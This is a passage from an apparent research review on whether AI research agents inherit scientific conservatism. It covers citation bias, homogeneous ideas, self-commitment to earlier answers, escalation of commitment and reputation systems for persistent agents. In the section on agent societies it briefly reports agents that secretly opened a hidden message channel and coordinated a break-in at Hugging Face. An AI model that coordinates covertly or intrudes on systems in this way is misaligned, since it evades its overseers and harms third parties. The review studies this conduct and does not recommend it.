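Other measurements also show that models favour famous papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the papers cited by ten models had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. That comparison exaggerates the models' bias, because human authors also cite famous papers more than typical ones. The preference for older work is less certain, since *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments in which models favoured recent papers.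 It also mentions evidence that models tend to recommend incremental research.

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, models favoured popular papers even without citation counts. All the candidates were moderately well known, yet the most popular tenth received 23.3 to 30.2 percent of citations, compared with the 15.6 percent expected from random choice. The preference evidently depends on a paper's content, not simply on recognising the paper, because one model's preferences barely changed when other models had reworded every title and abstract. Papers about core methods did better than applied papers.

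Using models from several companies didn't help much, because their preferences were similar. The best mixture of the eleven models still had 55 percent of the excess concentration of an average single model.

### The same ideas from different models

Language models also repeat research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language model generated 4,000 ideas on each of several topics, but only about 200 per topic were not near-duplicates of earlier ones. An idea can still look original to a reviewer who hasn't seen the other versions, and expert reviewers rated a selection of the model's ideas as more novel than ideas written by human researchers (5.64 points versus 4.84).

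Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 AI-generated ideas in 12 fields with human papers. Each idea started from five published papers, and most of the agents could search for more. The agents had instructions to produce novel ideas, in one case ideas "unlike anything seen before". Tang and Yang measured how far apart the ideas were in meaning, and found that they were spread 7.5 percent less widely than human papers from the same areas. Ideas from different models overlapped nearly as much as ideas from the same model.

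The AI ideas also stayed closer to their starting papers than later human work did, with an average distance of 0.322 compared with 0.410. This comparison is a little unfair, because a human paper had to cite only one of the five starting papers to count as later work, while the agents were given all five. Mathematics was the only field in which AI ideas were not narrower than human papers, though even there they stayed closer to their starting papers.

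Researchers dispute how much of this similarity comes from the models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that language models converge on the same answers. They found that much of the measured similarity was what one would expect from answers to the same prompt, though some remained after allowing for this. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Prompts could also explain part of Tang and Yang's gap, since their agents were following instructions that no human author had received.

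In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found that instructions matter. They had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature up to 2025, then compared these with papers that people published in 2026. They scored diversity by how rarely a proposal shared its problem, motivation, approach or plan with similar proposals. On the topic of machine-learning systems, proposals by the model K2 Horizon scored 49 percent when it chose freely and 83 percent when each agent was assigned a topic. The human papers scored 85 percent.

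But more varied proposals were not much closer to what human researchers went on to do. On average, the models' proposals agreed with the human papers only 18 percent as much as the human papers agreed with one another. To check whether the models had noticed opportunities that people missed, eleven reviewers rated a sample without knowing which documents came from AI. They gave AI proposals that resembled no human paper 47 points out of 100 for expected success, compared with 72 for human papers that resembled no AI proposal. Some of the AI proposals may still be ahead of their time, since human reviewers can share their field's blind spots.

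Agents seem to vary their methods when they analyse data. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran two coding agents 20 times each on the question of whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Codex tried about as many different analyses as teams of human researchers had, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many. This variety was within an accepted way of doing social science, so it suggests that AI researchers could explore a framework thoroughly, but it is little evidence of whether they would abandon one.

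*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that studies most consistently identify the main cause of repetitive output as later training, in which developers adjust a model towards responses people prefer. If so, the problem may be easier to fix than if it came from the whole scientific literature. Operators can also work around it. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) proposes generating ideas separately for each researcher, then choosing a set with less overlap between researchers.

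### Narrower topics among scientists who use AI

The largest study of how AI affects the range of topics scientists study, published in *Nature*, concerns human scientists who use AI as a tool. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans examined more than 40 million natural science papers from four decades. According to the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. But research that used AI covered a nearly 5 percent narrower range of topics, and the papers that followed it engaged with one another over 20 percent less.

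According to the researchers, AI draws people towards established problems because it works best where data is plentiful. This pattern appeared with older forms of machine learning as well as with language models, so the habits of language models can't be the whole cause. Human career incentives may well contribute, since a tool that triples someone's output is hard to resist even if it works only on familiar questions.

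An AI researcher with no career would still have a reason to choose data-rich problems. In the switching condition, r is small where the data already exists and large where someone has to collect it. If an operator judged the AI by results per hour, it would probably end up working on the same topics as an ambitious young scientist.

### Planck's principle and the replacement of models

Developers replace models within months, so if Planck's principle applied to them, prevailing views would change far more often in research done by AIs than in research done by humans. Four of the six models that Zhong and colleagues tested came out between 21 July and 3 September 2026.

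However, a new model is not much like the newcomers in the star-death study, who mostly came from outside the subfield and relied less on the star's work. The model has been trained on the star's papers, the papers that cite them and the textbooks based on them.

So far, new models seem to keep many of older models' preferences. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, GPT-5 concentrated its citations slightly more than the older GPT-4.1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated them slightly less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single shared pattern explained around 70 percent of the variation across all eleven models' preferences. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the two models trained before 2026 anticipated more of that year's human research than the four newer ones. The models differed in too many ways for this to show that newer ones are worse, but it does show that a newer model won't necessarily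 do better.

The training corpus, text written by earlier models, reward models, evaluation suites and the developer's staff all outlast a retired model and can influence its successor.

The corpus changes slowly because old papers stay in it. Suppose a field has published 1,000 papers a year for thirty years under one framework, and a rival then captures half of all new papers. The rival accounts for 1,000 of 32,000 papers after two years, or about 3 percent, and 12.5 percent after ten. A model can still learn from a few textbooks that chemists abandoned a theory, however many old papers assume it, and developers can give recent papers more weight. The corpus is therefore most likely to preserve a paradigm during the dispute, before the literature records the outcome.

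Text from earlier models can also pass their habits on to new ones. Some of it enters the corpus by accident, and developers also deliberately train new models on the output of old ones. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a model picked up another model's bias by training only on number sequences the other had produced. *Narrowing the Horizon* cites several studies in which training on model-written text made output less diverse.

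Reading such text may be less harmful than training on it. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, eight models chose papers from a collection, and the experimenters added 120 model-written papers to it each round. After eleven rounds, the models' shared preference was neither weaker nor stronger. But the models' weights never changed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when each generation trains on the last one's papers.

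Reward models could preserve a paradigm more directly. A reward model trained on what scientists cited in 2025 would push even a completely new model towards that year's topics, for as long as the developer kept using that reward model.

Evaluation suites, the collections of tests developers use to compare models, keep the same definition of success in use. Twist and colleagues found that models chose Python more often than its share of public code would predict. They suspect that developers favoured Python when choosing training data or in later training, and they also mention Python-centred benchmarks. If a suite tests only established methods, a model earns no credit for using a better one. But suites go out of date as models master them, so developers regularly get the chance to change what they measure.

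The developer's staff could preserve every part of a paradigm, since they choose the data, the rewards and the tests. They have ordinary careers, which span many generations of models. If they were educated in the old framework and regard the new one as a fad, Planck's principle applies to them in its original form.

Replacing models also removes a benefit of overlapping human generations, which is that young scientists can keep a minority view alive for decades while their elders run the field. If most laboratories use a few similar models and update them at about the same time, a good idea could spread to every laboratory within a month, but there might be nobody left working on an idea that those models undervalue.

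### Patching old theories or replacing them

In *Could AI slow science?*, an essay from July 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI may keep flawed theories in use for longer by improving their predictions. Their example is the geocentric model, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Whenever its predictions were off, astronomers added another small circle, or epicycle, to a planet's path. The resulting model was about as accurate as the Sun-centred model, which prevailed because it was much simpler. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could produce the equivalent of epicycles in every field, and cite a study in which Vafa and colleagues trained a model on 10 million planetary orbits. The model predicted orbits very well without discovering the law of gravity.

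In the switching condition, better patches raise a, the output under the old paradigm. If AI raises a from 10 to 13 and leaves b at 14, the break-even goes from 3.5r to 14r. If it doubles both, the break-even stays at 3.5r. The argument therefore depends on AI helping the old paradigm more than the new one. That is plausible at first, because the old paradigm has most of the data and software, but less so as AI gets better at writing software and designing experiments. One reader objected that the essay discusses AI much like the language models of 2025, while the people it criticises predict something very different.

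One reason for optimism is that developers can change a model easily. Further training on invented documents changed what o3 believed about its grader, and similar training could teach a model a new framework, along with worked examples. One round of training updates every copy, whereas a university has to persuade its professors one by one. A developer can also keep the old version and compare it with the new one on the same problems.

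AI systems have also now solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They learned from the same literature as the experts who failed to solve these problems, so habits absorbed from it evidently don't prevent a model from finding what they missed. Sawhney and Sellke's remark about GPT-5 Pro was probably fair when they made it, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a permanent limit.

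Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a program can check a proof within seconds and an agent can discard a familiar approach as soon as it fails. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that in materials science, an attempt to make a new compound can take months, and the result still needs interpretation. An agent that prefers a familiar theory can therefore attribute a result that contradicts it to a flawed sample.

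## Sticking to earlier claims within a project

An agent can explain away an awkward result even if its training gave it no preference for the theory in question. Everything it has written during a project normally stays in its context, including the claim that the new result contradicts. Self-commitment is the tendency to keep an answer because it appears to be the model's own. It resembles a scientist's loyalty to a published position more closely than a habit learned in training does.

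### Seeing its own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured self-commitment with a two-turn design. In the first turn, a model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. In the second, it received advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and gave a final answer. The experimenters controlled whether the advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was left blank. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the experimenters replaced that answer with "xx".

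Most of the tests used Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions. It changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent of the time when it couldn't. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates rose to 39.2 and 85 percent. With no advice, the model never changed an answer it could see. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although it had received no new information.

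Kumaran and colleagues also tested three simpler explanations. One was that the model copied the visible answer without rereading the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even and showed it a wrong answer presented as its own. It changed that answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when it saw its real answer. It was evidently reading the question, though it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers. Another explanation was that text in the context has more influence than knowledge stored in the weights. But the gap was just as large for invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the context.

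The third explanation was that any earlier answer would act as an anchor, whoever gave it. When the experimenters told the model that the first answer came from a different model of similar size, it changed the answer 33.2 percent of the time with the answer visible and 31.3 percent with it hidden, not a significant difference. The model favoured the earlier answer only when that answer was presented as its own.

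Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model treats its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence behind it. That could be sensible in a long project, where one sentence in the notes may sum up hours of work that no longer fits in the context. In this experiment, however, the model could work out the answer again, so also relying on the visible answer meant counting the same evidence twice.

### Too much weight on contradiction

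To judge whether a model is stubborn, one needs to know how far it ought to move. Suppose it is 75 percent confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time picks the other one. The two can disagree in two ways. Either the model is right and the adviser wrong, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225, or the model is wrong and the adviser right, which has a probability of 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in its answer should now be

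0.225 / (0.225 + 0.175) = 0.5625

The model should be less sure but keep its answer. If the adviser were right 80 percent of the time, the model's confidence in that answer would fall to about 0.43, and it should switch. In general, it should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. The calculation assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the model's, which is doubtful for two models trained on the same data.

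When its first answer was hidden, Gemma overreacted to contrary advice, changing its confidence 2.6 times as much as the benchmark on average. Supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect. In the example, contrary advice would lower an ideal reasoner's confidence by about 19 percentage points, while a model that overreacted by this factor would fall from 75 percent to about 27 percent and switch answers. Unless Gemma's confidence was above about 77 percent, it tended to switch even when the adviser was no better than a coin toss, though such advice carries no information and should have had no effect.

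The same model therefore gave too much weight both to its own answers and to advice that contradicted them, and the two errors partly cancelled. After contrary advice, its confidence was about 30 points too low if it couldn't see its first answer and about 9 points too high if it could.

How an AI researcher responds to contrary evidence may depend heavily on whether the evidence contradicts it explicitly. A reviewer's objection does, but the agent has to work out what an odd measurement implies before it can see that the measurement contradicts a claim. Kumaran and colleagues tested only explicit advice, so their results are a better guide to how agents treat critics than to how they treat data. The models they tested are also old. Gemma 3 came out in early 2025, and GPT-4o and o1-preview, which also showed self-commitment, came out in 2024.

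### Newer models and the word "your"

The effect seems to be weaker in more recent models. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and recorded each model's position on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with a note falsely stating that the model had previously chosen a position it had not favoured. Three older models came to prefer that position in 80 to 100 percent of trials, compared with 29 to 47 percent when the note attributed it to "some people". Five newer models came to prefer the position falsely attributed to them in only 12 to 42 percent of trials, and GPT-5.4 was the least affected.

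Much of the effect came from the word "your". GPT-4o accepted the planted position 80.6 percent of the time when the note began "Note that your previous answer was", but only 13.3 percent of the time when "your" was missing. With Qwen-3.7-Max, a newer model, "your" had the full effect without "Note that". None of the wordings made much difference to GPT-5.4.

The trend is less clear than the two groups suggest. DeepSeek-V3.2, which Wang and Koch count as older, was released after Phi-4, which they count as newer. Most of the newer models are also more capable, so capability could matter more than release date. Moral dilemmas also have no agreed answer, so it is reasonable to give some weight to a previous judgement. A model might give less weight to its earlier claim about a fact it could check.

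A planted position was also hard to remove once a model had accepted it. When Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original view, the planted position still prevailed in 26 to 47 percent of these cases in seven of the eight models. The models had never reasoned their way to these positions, so they were defending a false record. An agent that reads a mistaken entry in its own project notes could defend it in the same way.

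Researchers can also find and remove a trace of self-commitment inside the model. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied 22 models with published weights. Armstrong inserted a Yes or No as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this shifted its answer to a different question about chess. The Yes and No versions of the conversation differed by a single word, so any difference in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) came from that word.

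In each model, the pattern of differences was much the same across topics. Armstrong calls it a commitment direction, because if the activations are pictured as a point in space, the pattern is a line along which the point moves. Removing movement along that line left at most 17 percent of the first answer's effect on the second, while removing movement along a random line left most of it.

However, in 15 of the 22 models Armstrong tested, a Yes to the first question usually made a Yes to the second less likely, so the effect isn't simply stubbornness. Such answers can still be consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport might deny that it is mainly a hobby. But in one model, replacing instructions for a survey respondent with instructions for a helpful assistant raised the share of pairs in which the answers moved together from 12 to 81 percent, so the same internal trace can evidently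 have opposite effects.

Removing the direction did little harm to most models' general ability to predict text, but it changed at least a third of two small models' answers to single questions. Armstrong advises against using the technique in practice without testing it on the intended task. The technique would be especially risky in research, where an agent's later conclusions should depend on its earlier findings.

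### Failing investments

Self-commitment means sticking to an earlier answer, but a research project also uses time and money. Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action because of those already spent on it.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted a classic experiment on escalation for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the original, people gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model played a financial executive who first gave $10 million to one of two company divisions. It then learned how that division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two.

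The model did the opposite of what people do and gave slightly less money to a division that had done badly if it had chosen that division itself. It gave $4.65 million on average in that case, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the choice. When the division had done well, the average was above $14 million in both cases. The prompt had also warned the model that it would lose its job if its judgement was poor. Such a threat need not discourage a change of mind, because admitting the mistake was the best way to show good judgement.

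In the second study, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment. It never endorsed putting more money into a failing division, but it endorsed moving the money elsewhere only 12.6 percent of the time. After a success, it endorsed moving the money away from the successful division 85.8 percent of the time. These answers are hard to reconcile with good sense, so the study is weak evidence that the model was rational.

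In the third study, two copies of the model discussed a failing investment for three rounds. When one copy was in charge and the other only advised, 46.2 percent of the pairs escalated, compared with 99.2 percent when the two were equals. If this held for research, a team of equal agents could be more likely to stick to its earlier claims than a single agent.

The figures reported for this study are inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues give one division's average share of the money as 46.2 percent in one condition and 99.2 percent in the other, the same as the escalation rates. Those averages would combine to about 73 percent, but the paper reports an overall average of 48.7 percent. The 99.2 percent figure therefore needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

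Wang and Koch had a model reconsider its position after reading arguments from three other copies of itself. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max became most confident in their original positions when one copy agreed with them and two disagreed, even more than when all three agreed. One agreeing copy may therefore be enough to keep some agents from changing their minds.

In the last study by Barkett and colleagues, the model played a vice president who had championed one division for over twenty years. That division was declining while its rival gained ground. The vice president's stock options depended on the division, their job and reputation were at risk, and they were going through a divorce with a child's tuition to pay. The model gave the failing division an average of 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget, and at least 60 percent in 97 percent of the 2,000 runs.

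This is the closest thing here to a career incentive, but the experiment had no neutral control. Barkett and colleagues compared the average with an even split, but nobody had shown that the model would choose an even split without the personal details. A proper control would describe the same two divisions and leave out the character's history. In the first study, the model gave the failing division only about 23 percent of the money, which suggests that it would favour the stronger division in such a control, but the scenario and the budget were different.

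The prompt also combined several pressures, so we can't tell from the result which mattered. The stock options alone gave the character a financial reason to support the division. The model may also have simply been playing the part well, since its instructions described a leader concerned about their legacy. The study does show that a model that had cut its losses in another scenario can make poor decisions when its prompt describes a career. An operator could cause something similar by telling an agent that it is a professor who has spent twenty years defending a theory, though this is easy to avoid.

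### Changing course in research projects

Research agents often fail to revise their hypotheses, but the pattern of failures doesn't look much like attachment. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* covered eight scientific domains and used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, models from 2024 and 2025. Agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the logs, never updated a belief in 71 percent, and stated hypotheses without testing them in 53 percent.

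Agents ignored evidence less often in tasks where they had to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying an unknown chemical (60 percent of logs), than in tasks where they mainly had to follow a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation (82 percent). If they were ignoring evidence to protect their hypotheses, we would expect the reverse. Procedures may produce more routine results that need no response, which would explain some of the difference, but the pattern still counts against attachment to hypotheses as the cause.

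The same study put the early steps of previous runs into an agent's history, as if the agent had taken them itself. In the procedural tasks, steps from failed runs had little effect on how often the agent succeeded. So the agent could recover from a bad start that appeared to be its own, at least when the task was fairly easy.

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, saw a similar gap with the newer GPT-5.5. Their agents had to work out which crystal structures a particular simulation model favours for a family of compounds, and explain why. In three runs, an agent with ordinary planning tools spent 83 percent of its classified steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. A reader of the log could not tell whether the agent had changed its mind without recording it.

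The two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used stronger models from 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8 in both main runs, and gave them far more time. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly because of small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work.

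Neither agent started over, although both had plenty of time. The second had about 110 hours left when it stopped looking for a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. In the switching condition, a large T and a small r should favour changing direction. The experimenters suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned about research from people, who work much more slowly.

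The agents were nevertheless quite willing to give up claims that would have made their papers more attractive. One dropped its planned main finding after an early test failed, then tested a rival method and got a result that overturned its new main finding too. A scientist protecting a reputation might have left that second test out. The agents did keep to the general direction of the project, but their instructions could explain this without any concern for reputation, because they required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

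The experimenters repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in many of the same ways, although it used up its budget in just over two days. They disagree about what caused the failures. Some blame a lack of creativity or judgement, and others blame "epistemic lock-in", which is closer to self-commitment.

The tests of stake, protection and persistence help to separate these explanations.

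| Behaviour | Does it depend on a stake? | Does it protect earlier work or standing? | How long does it last? | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an answer labelled as the model's own (Kumaran and colleagues; Wang and Koch) | Only if being consistent counts as a stake, since nothing else was at risk | Yes, it fades or disappears when the answer is someone else's | Until the answer leaves the context | 2024 to 2026, mostly weaker in newer ones |
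| Funding a failing division in the role of an executive (Barkett and colleagues) | Probably, but there was no control | Yes, within the role | Until the prompt changes | o4-mini, from 2025 |
| Ignoring evidence in research tasks (*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*) | Nobody varied the stakes | Probably not, since it was more common with no hypothesis to defend | It recurs across tasks | Three models from 2024 and 2025 |
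| Failing to restart a project (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) | Nobody varied the stakes | Unclear, since the agents gave up attractive claims | At least for the length of a project | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026 |

Self-commitment is therefore a real but weak analogue of a career incentive. It makes a conclusion depend on whose claim is at risk, even when the evidence is the same. But it has appeared mainly in short questions, and it lasts only as long as the context. Most of the failures in research tasks look more like poor reasoning.

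A fairly simple experiment could show how much self-commitment contributes to agents sticking to earlier claims in research. An experimenter would give copies of one agent the same half-finished project and the same contradictory result, telling half that the earlier conclusion was their own and half that it was a colleague's. In a second comparison, the experimenter could tell some copies that a retraction would lower their score. If the copies changed course equally often in every condition, any reluctance to do so would have to come from something other than attachment or incentives.

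### Hiding authorship, fresh copies and written beliefs

The easiest remedy for self-commitment is for an operator to label an agent's earlier conclusions as someone else's draft, which was enough to remove the effect in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. But self-commitment also restrains overreaction to criticism, so an agent that no longer regards a sound result as its own might give it up as soon as a reviewer complains. In a long project, the agent might also recognise its own work from the files, and nobody has tested the remedy at that scale.

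A fresh copy of the model can act as judge instead. It has no earlier answer to defend, and the operator can choose what it reads. In the two case studies, the judge was a separate copy that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, though it was usually milder than they were. Both papers were poor, so the trial doesn't show whether the judge would have recognised a good one.

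The weak point was how the agents responded to the reviews. They narrowed their claims and added caveats, but didn't reconsider the project. They also gave too much weight to one lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended acceptance, and mentioned its verdict in their final reports. Human authors do this too. A fresh judge is therefore likely to help more if its verdict has consequences. For example, the operator's software could start a new agent on the same question after several rejections in a row.

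The new agent would probably have to begin without the old files. A software fault forced the experimenters to clear the context fourteen times in one project and five times in the other, and each time the agent resumed from its project files and a short note about the error. The two papers were about equally bad and failed in the same ways, so the extra resets evidently did not bring fresh thinking. Two projects are too few to establish much, but it makes sense that a copy that reads the old plan will tend to continue it. The agents could also have started again by giving the question to subagents with a clean context, but they rarely did.

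Even a fully fresh copy can correct only for what the first agent wrote during the project, not for the habits and blind spots they share because they have the same weights.

Another approach is to have the agent record its beliefs before it reads any criticism. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), the agent lists its main claims, its confidence in each and the checks that support it. When a complaint arrives, the agent consults this list. It keeps a claim it has checked if the complaint is vague, and investigates if the complaint is specific.

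Bui tested this on five Gemini models, the newest of them Gemini 4.0 Argon. When a user complained about working code without naming a fault, the models wrongly reversed their verdict on 12.2 percent of the requirements that the code met, compared with 0.02 percent when they had a list. Even Argon reversed itself about one time in ten without a list, so overreaction to criticism persists in models newer than those Kumaran and colleagues studied.

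The list helped more when it was written before the complaint. Bui had the models defend 75 sound reports against mistaken complaints and correct 25 flawed ones after valid complaints. Without a list, 58 of the 100 reports were acceptable afterwards. A list written before the complaint raised this to 89, but one written after it raised it only to 65, apparently because the models adjusted their recorded beliefs to suit the critic. The early list did not noticeably reduce valid corrections, as the models fixed 23 of the 25 flawed reports with it and 24 without it.

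But a written record can also cause the problem it is meant to solve. Bui found that smaller models sometimes became committed to unfinished code when they recorded their claims before running tests. Some also kept early guesses in financial calculations despite a helpful hint that should have corrected them. A mistaken complaint from one round could also reappear in a later list as established fact. Argon, which needed the least help, ended up slightly less accurate on difficult academic questions, at 63.8 percent compared with 68.1. Recording beliefs seems to work best after an agent has run its tests and before it hears from a critic.

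Takahara and Mizoguchi use a more formal record designed for research. Their agent enters each hypothesis in a permanent log with a probability, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It may call a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. In a study of how two of the metals in a family of crystals are arranged, for example, the agent gave one textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then refuted it after evidence lowered the probability to 0.14. It proposed a refined version at 0.58, refuted that at 0.18, and turned to other explanations.

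With the log, the agent regularly updated its beliefs after collecting evidence. The experiment did not measure whether the agent's conclusions became more accurate, and the agent decided which evidence to trust and how much to change its beliefs. Every hypothesis it gave an initial probability above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent may have reserved high probabilities for good ideas, or it may have judged the ideas it favored too leniently. Hypotheses it built by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.35 for entirely new ones, so the ideas that survived best were also the ones it had put the most work into. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest having an independent agent review the evidence. That agent might be most useful if it tried to refute whatever the first agent believes most strongly.

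## Agents with lasting records and reputations

Self-commitment ends when an operator clears an agent's context. But some designers now build AI researchers that keep a name, a memory and a public record from one project to the next. These agents can have a reputation to lose, so L in the switching condition is no longer zero.

### Why designers give agents identities

When thousands of agents work on related problems, they need to track which agents have already tried what, and stable names and memories make that easier. Agent4Science, a social network for AI agents built at the University of Chicago, lets people give each agent a personality and a field of expertise. According to UChicago CS News, the agents share, review and debate papers. Names also help with accountability, since an operator can trace a false claim to the agent that made it.

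The most pressing reason to keep lasting records of agents' work is probably the cost of computing. An operator who can't fund every experiment has to choose between agents, and an agent's past results are evidence of how well it would use the next grant.

Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, argue that a large population of agents will organise themselves even if nobody designs an organisation for them. They cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations found a hidden way to exchange messages and used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days the agents had coordinators, recruiters and separate workstreams. The incident shows that agents can invent roles, but not that they compete for reputation. The paper also cites an experiment in which reputation sustained cooperation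 in only one of three model families, so designers can't assume that agents respond to reputation as people do.

### Research City

Asaria and colleagues built a society of this kind, called Research City, in which some ten thousand agents have done research. A few hundred of them are principal investigators, persistent agents that belong to laboratories and compete for computing time. Each has its own research approach and tolerance for risk. When one wins a grant, it directs around a hundred other agents. A single human, the "mayor", chooses the topics and the total budget but doesn't tell any agent what to work on.

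The mayor opens each round with a call for proposals that sets a topic, a budget and a time horizon. Every principal investigator in the invited laboratories either writes a proposal or declines, and an agent that declines must argue in writing against doing the work. Three AI judges then score each proposal independently, one on whether the method supports the claim, another on whether the work is worth its cost, and the third on whether the risk is worth taking. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants.

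Each principal investigator keeps a dated record of its proposals, refusals, projects and results. Its reputation depends on how its projects turned out, and the designers can decide whether the judges see that reputation.

So far the laboratories have filed about 150 proposals and won a few dozen grants. The mayor asked them to improve pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, but didn't specify a technique. Their work converged on "growth", building a large model out of a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One of the first laboratories found a small gain but couldn't say whether the small model's training should count towards the total compute.

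A laboratory with no stake in those numbers then proposed rebuilding the experiment with that cost included. It found that growth reached the same quality with about 30 percent less computing. Other laboratories tested the claim and did not all agree, and the mayor has opened a new call to settle the matter.

The laboratories also reported failures. One found that its measurement contradicted the prediction in its proposal, and another found that neither of its remedies for a demographic bias worked. These are good signs, but the laboratories lost no money by being honest, because a grant pays for the proposal, whatever the result. Asaria and colleagues note that the effect on reputation depends on what the record counts as success. If only confirmed hypotheses counted, an agent would have a reputation to protect when its hypothesis failed.

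### How a record becomes a career

In 1968 Merton coined the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of people who already have credit and resources to receive more of both than merit explains. Asaria and colleagues predict that this effect will appear in Research City as soon as reputation affects funding.

Suppose two equally good laboratories compete for one grant in each of ten calls, always with equally strong proposals. A coin toss decides the first call. If the judges then add even one point for past success, and every funded project succeeds, the winner of the toss also wins the other nine. Anyone who read the record would see ten successes against none and conclude that the winner was far better. Real proposals vary in quality, so the gap in successes would usually be smaller, but the record would still exaggerate how much the laboratories differ.

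All of this can happen even if the agents don't care about their standing. Funded laboratories write more papers, and in Research City the papers from one internal conference become the literature that the next proposals cite. A laboratory that was lucky early could therefore shape what the others work on.

A record could also affect when an agent gives up a theory. Suppose an agent can learn a new method without loss (r = 0) but would lose 20 units of reputation by abandoning its published claim. If the old method produces 10 units per period and the new one 14, as in the earlier example, the agent gains from switching only if more than five periods remain.

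A persistent agent never retires, so it should switch readily if it looks far enough ahead. But each call has a time horizon, and an agent that considers only its next grant, lasting perhaps three periods, would do better to stay. Grant length may therefore matter as much as the size of the reputation. Asaria and colleagues plan to test the related claim that short horizons favour incremental work, which they can do by varying the horizon of each call.

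Records can also be wrong. In one funded project, an agent looked through the jobs running on shared computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results. This may have been simple confusion, but if a better reputation brought more computing time, the agent would have benefited from the mistake.

### Earning the right to publish

In MoltJournal, the experimental journal that Törnberg designed and runs, operators earn credits when their agents write adequate reviews or editorial decisions, and spend credits when they submit papers. Submitting a paper that needs more evaluation takes more credits. According to *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science (Torres, 2026), an editor decides whether each review is adequate, and software enforces the rules without an editor-in-chief.

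Human scientists review one another's work partly out of professional obligation, and the effort of writing a paper limits how many need review. Agents have no such obligation and can produce papers almost without limit, which is the problem the rule addresses. Törnberg acknowledges that credits could encourage superficial reviews or collusion, and suggests reviewing the reviews.

Credits don't have to distort reviewers' verdicts, because a reviewer earns the same amount for an adequate review whether it recommends acceptance or rejection. MoltJournal also judges a paper's soundness separately from its importance. It doesn't have to reserve space for the most exciting findings, so a reviewer gains little by keeping a rival out.

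How editors are chosen is a bigger worry. MoltJournal gives editorial authority to those who have performed well, which could create a Matthew effect in authority rather than money. Törnberg warns that such a system may reward conformity and concentrate power among established evaluators.

### A community of 936 agents

A 2026 experiment offers some evidence of how agents behave when others can see their claims. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes several habits that human science struggles to maintain. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 publicly admitted mistakes before their papers came out, 32 times in all and often within hours of announcing a result. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often.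 Only 22.6 percent of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

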